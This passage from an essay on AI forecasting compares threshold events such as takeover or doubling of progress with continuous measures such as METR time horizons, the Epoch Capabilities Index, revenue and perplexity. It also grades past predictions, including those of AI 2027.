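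Other readers debated how far apart Ord's three events might be. One thought that AI could double the rate of progress and make half of all people unemployable several years before it could take over, because it might do most paid work while still lacking some human abilities. Another replied that AI that capable would also speed up AI research enormously, and would soon become far more capable than people. If so, the three events would come close together and Ord's loose wording would matter little, but if AI's abilities stayed uneven, a forecaster would need to give a separate date for each event.

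Ord also joins his examples with "or", but his own forecast, with a median of 2038, is for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. If each event had an independent 50% chance of happening by 2038, there would be a 75% chance of at least one and a 25% chance of both. The events are probably related, which would bring those figures closer together, but choosing between "and" and "or" would make the forecast clearer and take no extra research.

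In his essay on GDP, Kokotajlo sides with Ord. He would rather work hard to make a relevant definition precise than start with a precise but irrelevant one. He still sees some use for proxies, and thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better one than GDP.

Ord is right that a precise question can distract people from the date they need. But if nobody can tell when his threshold has been crossed, nobody can check whether his forecast was accurate. His threshold is therefore better suited to planning than to comparing forecasters.

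### Adding up the uncertainty

Ord's point about needing a second forecast can be written as a sum:

relevant date = proxy date + lag.

The lag is the time from the proxy to the event that matters, and it is negative if the proxy comes second. Suppose the average forecast for the proxy is the start of 2034, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the average lag is 2 years, with a standard deviation of 4. The average relevant date is then the start of 2036. If the proxy date and the lag are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the relevant date is

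√(3² + 4²) = 5 years.

If they have a correlation of ρ, it becomes

√(3² + 4² + 2 × ρ × 3 × 4) = √(25 + 24ρ).

The last column of this table gives the date by which the relevant event has a 10% chance of happening, assuming a normal distribution.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | 10% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 years | mid-2031 |
| 0 | 5.0 years | mid-2029 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 years | early 2028 |
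| 1 | 7.0 years | start of 2027 |

The correlation would be positive if the same obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, delayed both the proxy and what follows it. But it could also be negative, with a late proxy followed by a short lag. Cotra argues that if AI takes several more years to acquire the skills for self-sufficiency, earlier systems will already have automated much of the industry, and the remaining steps will be quick.

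A forecaster who adds the average lag but ignores its uncertainty keeps the proxy's standard deviation of 3 years and puts the 10% date in early 2032. In the independent case, that is about two and a half years too late, which is a serious mistake if safety work must be finished in time with 90% confidence.

Still, the lag is uncertain with or without the proxy. A forecaster who estimates the relevant date directly has to consider the same delays, but may do so without noticing. Forecasting the lag separately takes more work, but doesn't necessarily make the result less accurate.

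A precise proxy is most useful when the lag is short and well understood. If the standard deviation of the lag were 1 year instead of 4, the total in the independent case would be √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 years, and only 1 year of uncertainty would remain once the proxy had happened. With the original lag, 4 of the 5 years would remain, so people would learn much less from the proxy about how long they had left.

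A proxy meant as a warning also has to come before the event. If it comes 2 years before the event on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years, there is a 31% chance that it comes after the event. With a standard deviation of 1 year, the chance is only 2%. Self-sufficiency could therefore easily fail as a warning of takeover, even if people could date it exactly.

Even an exact date for one AI milestone can leave the date of a later one very uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

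A proxy with an uncertain lag can still help identify who forecasts well, because people can check whether it has happened. Forecasters who use one should publish the proxy date and the lag separately, along with any correlation they expect between the two. A reader who accepts the proxy date but expects a lag of six years instead of two can then change that number and keep the rest of the forecast.

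## Can a continuous measure replace a threshold?

Some forecasters predict a quantity instead of dating an event. For example, they might predict how long a software task the best AI will be able to finish at the end of 2027. An event like TED-AI happens only once, so a forecaster may wait ten years to find out whether a date was right. A quantity measured every few months can show much sooner whether AI is ahead of or behind a forecast. People who disagree about what counts as AGI can still agree on the number.

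The best-known quantity of this kind is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The original 170 mostly involved software. One asked which of four files was a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes eight hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
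2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task's length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

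The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1. It has a 50% chance at a two-hour task, a 20% chance at an eight-hour task and an 80% chance at a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. On the same curve, the agent's 99% horizon would be only 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

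A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. A 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

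A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make some repairs to METR's own software. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's horizons are closer to the contractor's time because the people it hires are new to each task.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models rose from 2 seconds (GPT-2) to 110 minutes (o3). It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

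### When models outgrow the tasks

In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a middle range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) saw this as a sign that her forecast was too low, but she didn't take the figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

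That interval spans log₂(66/5.3) = 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra's whole middle range also fits inside the interval, so a measurement this imprecise couldn't have shown whether her forecast was right.

The estimates are this uncertain because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length. In May 2026, when it added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

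A few tasks can change the result even for weaker models. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an official 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require many hours of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so ten tasks of one working month (167 hours) each would take 10 × 4 × 167 = 6,680 hours, more than two and a half times the total for the original study. METR already saves some of this effort by using an expert's estimate where it lacks good human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR does this for 29% of the tasks in its current set.

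*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding such tasks makes the measure more relevant to research, but a computer can't grade them, so the measure loses some of the objectivity that made time horizons attractive.

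### Is the trend more reliable than the readings?

METR's method treats the human times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without those simplifications. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

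An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but it does shift the date at which a model reaches any fixed horizon. A factor of 2.3 shifts that date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler also found a bias that could affect the trend itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

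Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that AI improves by equal amounts. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If so, a curve may bend upwards because of the measure's units, even if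 the underlying ability isn't accelerating.

### What the LEAP panel expected

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Mythos's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. With almost eight months of the year left, this was already above the public's forecast and only 0.3 hours below the experts'.

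The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates are surprisingly late given the experts' other forecast, that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That growth implies a doubling about every seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours in September 2027. Either many experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they didn't check one answer against the other.

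### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

A horizon measured on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work, even in software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

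The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's conversion from scores on a broader index of AI capabilities, not a METR measurement, so part of the largest gap could come from the conversion. Two differences in what the figures measure might also explain much of the gap between matched models.

The first is familiarity. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own engineers would need, METR's contractor effect could account for a factor of 5 to 18.

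The second effect comes from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. Real requests may include some that nobody could fulfil, while METR removes broken tasks from its set. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI must succeed at 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. On the example curve above, success is 80% at 1/4 of the 50% horizon and 94% at 1/16 of it, so the 80% horizon becomes four times shorter. Together the two effects would shorten it by a factor of 20 to 72.

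Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A constant factor wouldn't explain the slower growth. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that horizons on real work will follow METR's curve.

### A curve still needs a threshold

Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, a forecaster would still have to decide which horizon is long enough for AI to run a company's software work. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement showing that one year was the right figure. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

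How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how the time horizon grows. Mythos had a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is log₂(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3 doublings away, and a three-year horizon is 10.9 doublings away. The table compares a constant doubling time with a shrinking one.

| Horizon needed for AC | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
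|---|---|---|
| 1 year | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | August 2028 |
| No finite horizon is enough | Never | September 2029 |

The last date, though strange, follows from the arithmetic. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI's success rate stays above 80% however long the task is.

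That case matters because Lifland and colleagues doubted in August that any finite horizon corresponds to AC. They didn't know which value to choose, and they noted that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. A finite value might not work because human engineers can keep a project going for decades, so an AI that replaces them may need a success rate that doesn't fall with task length. An AI could also do very long tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, yet be unable to find out what a colleague wants.

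Lifland and colleagues now give more weight to how much AI speeds up engineers, because they find it easier to say how large that speed-up would be at AC. But data on the speed-up are poor and time horizons remain easier to measure, so forecasters must choose between better data and a clearer threshold.

### An index of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it does not depend on a single set of tasks.

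As a simplified example, suppose models A and B score 50% and 90% on an easy benchmark, and 10% and 50% on a hard one. From A to B, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1:1 to 9:1 on the easy benchmark and from 1:9 to 1:1 on the hard one. Both are ninefold increases, so B's lead over A is the same on both benchmarks by this measure. Once the index has fixed the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks, it can compare a new model tested only on the hard one with an old model tested only on the easy one.

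This lets the index continue when models master a benchmark, provided somebody keeps adding harder ones. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the score is harder to interpret. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the best AI at 161 and the rate of progress at 15 points a year. Readers can picture a task that takes a person two hours, but to make sense of 161 points they need to see which models score 150 or 170. A forecaster who expects AC at a certain score also has to justify choosing that score.

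### Revenue as a predictor

Revenue is another candidate, because customers pay for what AI does for them and not for its test scores. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue (its latest month's revenue times twelve) had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the index rises from E₁ to E₂, revenue R therefore changes according to

R₂ = R₁ × 10^((E₂ − E₁)/15).

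Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar allows the forecast to change if, for example, companies build data centres more slowly or AI speeds up its own development. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn when it reached AC, and use that figure to find the date.

The relationship can't continue for long. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, and another 30 points would take that to $6.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of American GDP. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow soon. They use a current growth rate of five to seven times a year, though Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. They also warn that revenue depends on profit margins and on how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and training. A company that reached AC could earn very little from it at first if it kept the system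 for its own research.

### Setting limits by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a continuous measure to restrain AI as well as forecast it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

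The suggested measure, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Suppose a model gives the next three words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in this example. A lower loss means better predictions.

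Perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions as an ordinary benchmark does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate to be one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than limiting computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

In Pachocki's figures, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. An error of 0.02 in setting or measuring a loss limit would be nearly a tenth of that 0.23 drop. Loss also doesn't show where human ability lies, because people are poor at guessing the next fragment of a computer program, and this has little to do with whether they can write one.

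Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and loss doesn't measure what the model gains from this. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index has roughly the same scale as Epoch's, the difference is about a year of progress.
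- It is easy to game. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so two companies with the same loss may have models of different strength.
- It would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss leaves free. Kaplan thinks that could be the more dangerous path.

Pachocki had proposed basing limits on loss "and other measurements", which partly answers the first objection. The third objection is more serious because it concerns what happens after companies adopt the limit. A forecaster who uses loss to predict ability relies on the past relationship between the two, and a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to break that relationship.

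### Which quantities did people forecast well?

Several people have now compared old forecasts with results. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many numbers so that readers could check its scenario later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

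A pace converts easily into a date. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI begin to take off 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, in December 2027. At 90%, it would begin after 23 months, in March 2027. Both dates assume that the ratio stays the same, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause somewhat more delay.

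The average hides large differences between the measures:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A company valuation of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June. Counting from April, that took about three times as long as predicted.
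- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% by counting every prediction separately. They preferred the lower figures.

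Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October. He found that most other forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
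| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most but still far too low, which he blames on two mistakes. He assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate, and he treated equal percentage-point gains as equally hard. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so steady progress from a low score can look like a sudden jump. Forecasters can avoid the second mistake by extrapolating the odds of success instead of the percentage.

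AI company leaders have been better forecasters than their reputation suggests. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen months. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they only had to expect little change to get that right.

The least accurate forecast in Todd's review was of an event. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem, and their median answer of about 2054 was wrong by 28 years. The forecasts of quantities were wrong by months or a few years. One example doesn't prove that quantities are easier to forecast, and most of the quantity forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, which left less room for error. But a forecaster watching FrontierMath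 could have seen by the end of 2025, when the best score was already 40%, that AI was improving at mathematics much faster than expected.

### Predictions that were hard to grade

Some of *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions couldn't be compared with reliable data. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could only guess that nobody had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. In August, the group didn't grade its prediction for the computing power of China's largest AI company.

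Other predictions turned out to rely on the wrong measure or to be ambiguous. The scenario used a particular opinion survey to track public attention to AI. The survey showed no increase, but the forecasters thought AI had obviously become more prominent, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but hadn't said whether that included the company's own AI agents.

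The research speed-up from AI was especially hard to grade. In February it appeared to be behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. They had revised their estimates of both the past and present speed-up, and outsiders can't check either without the companies' private data.
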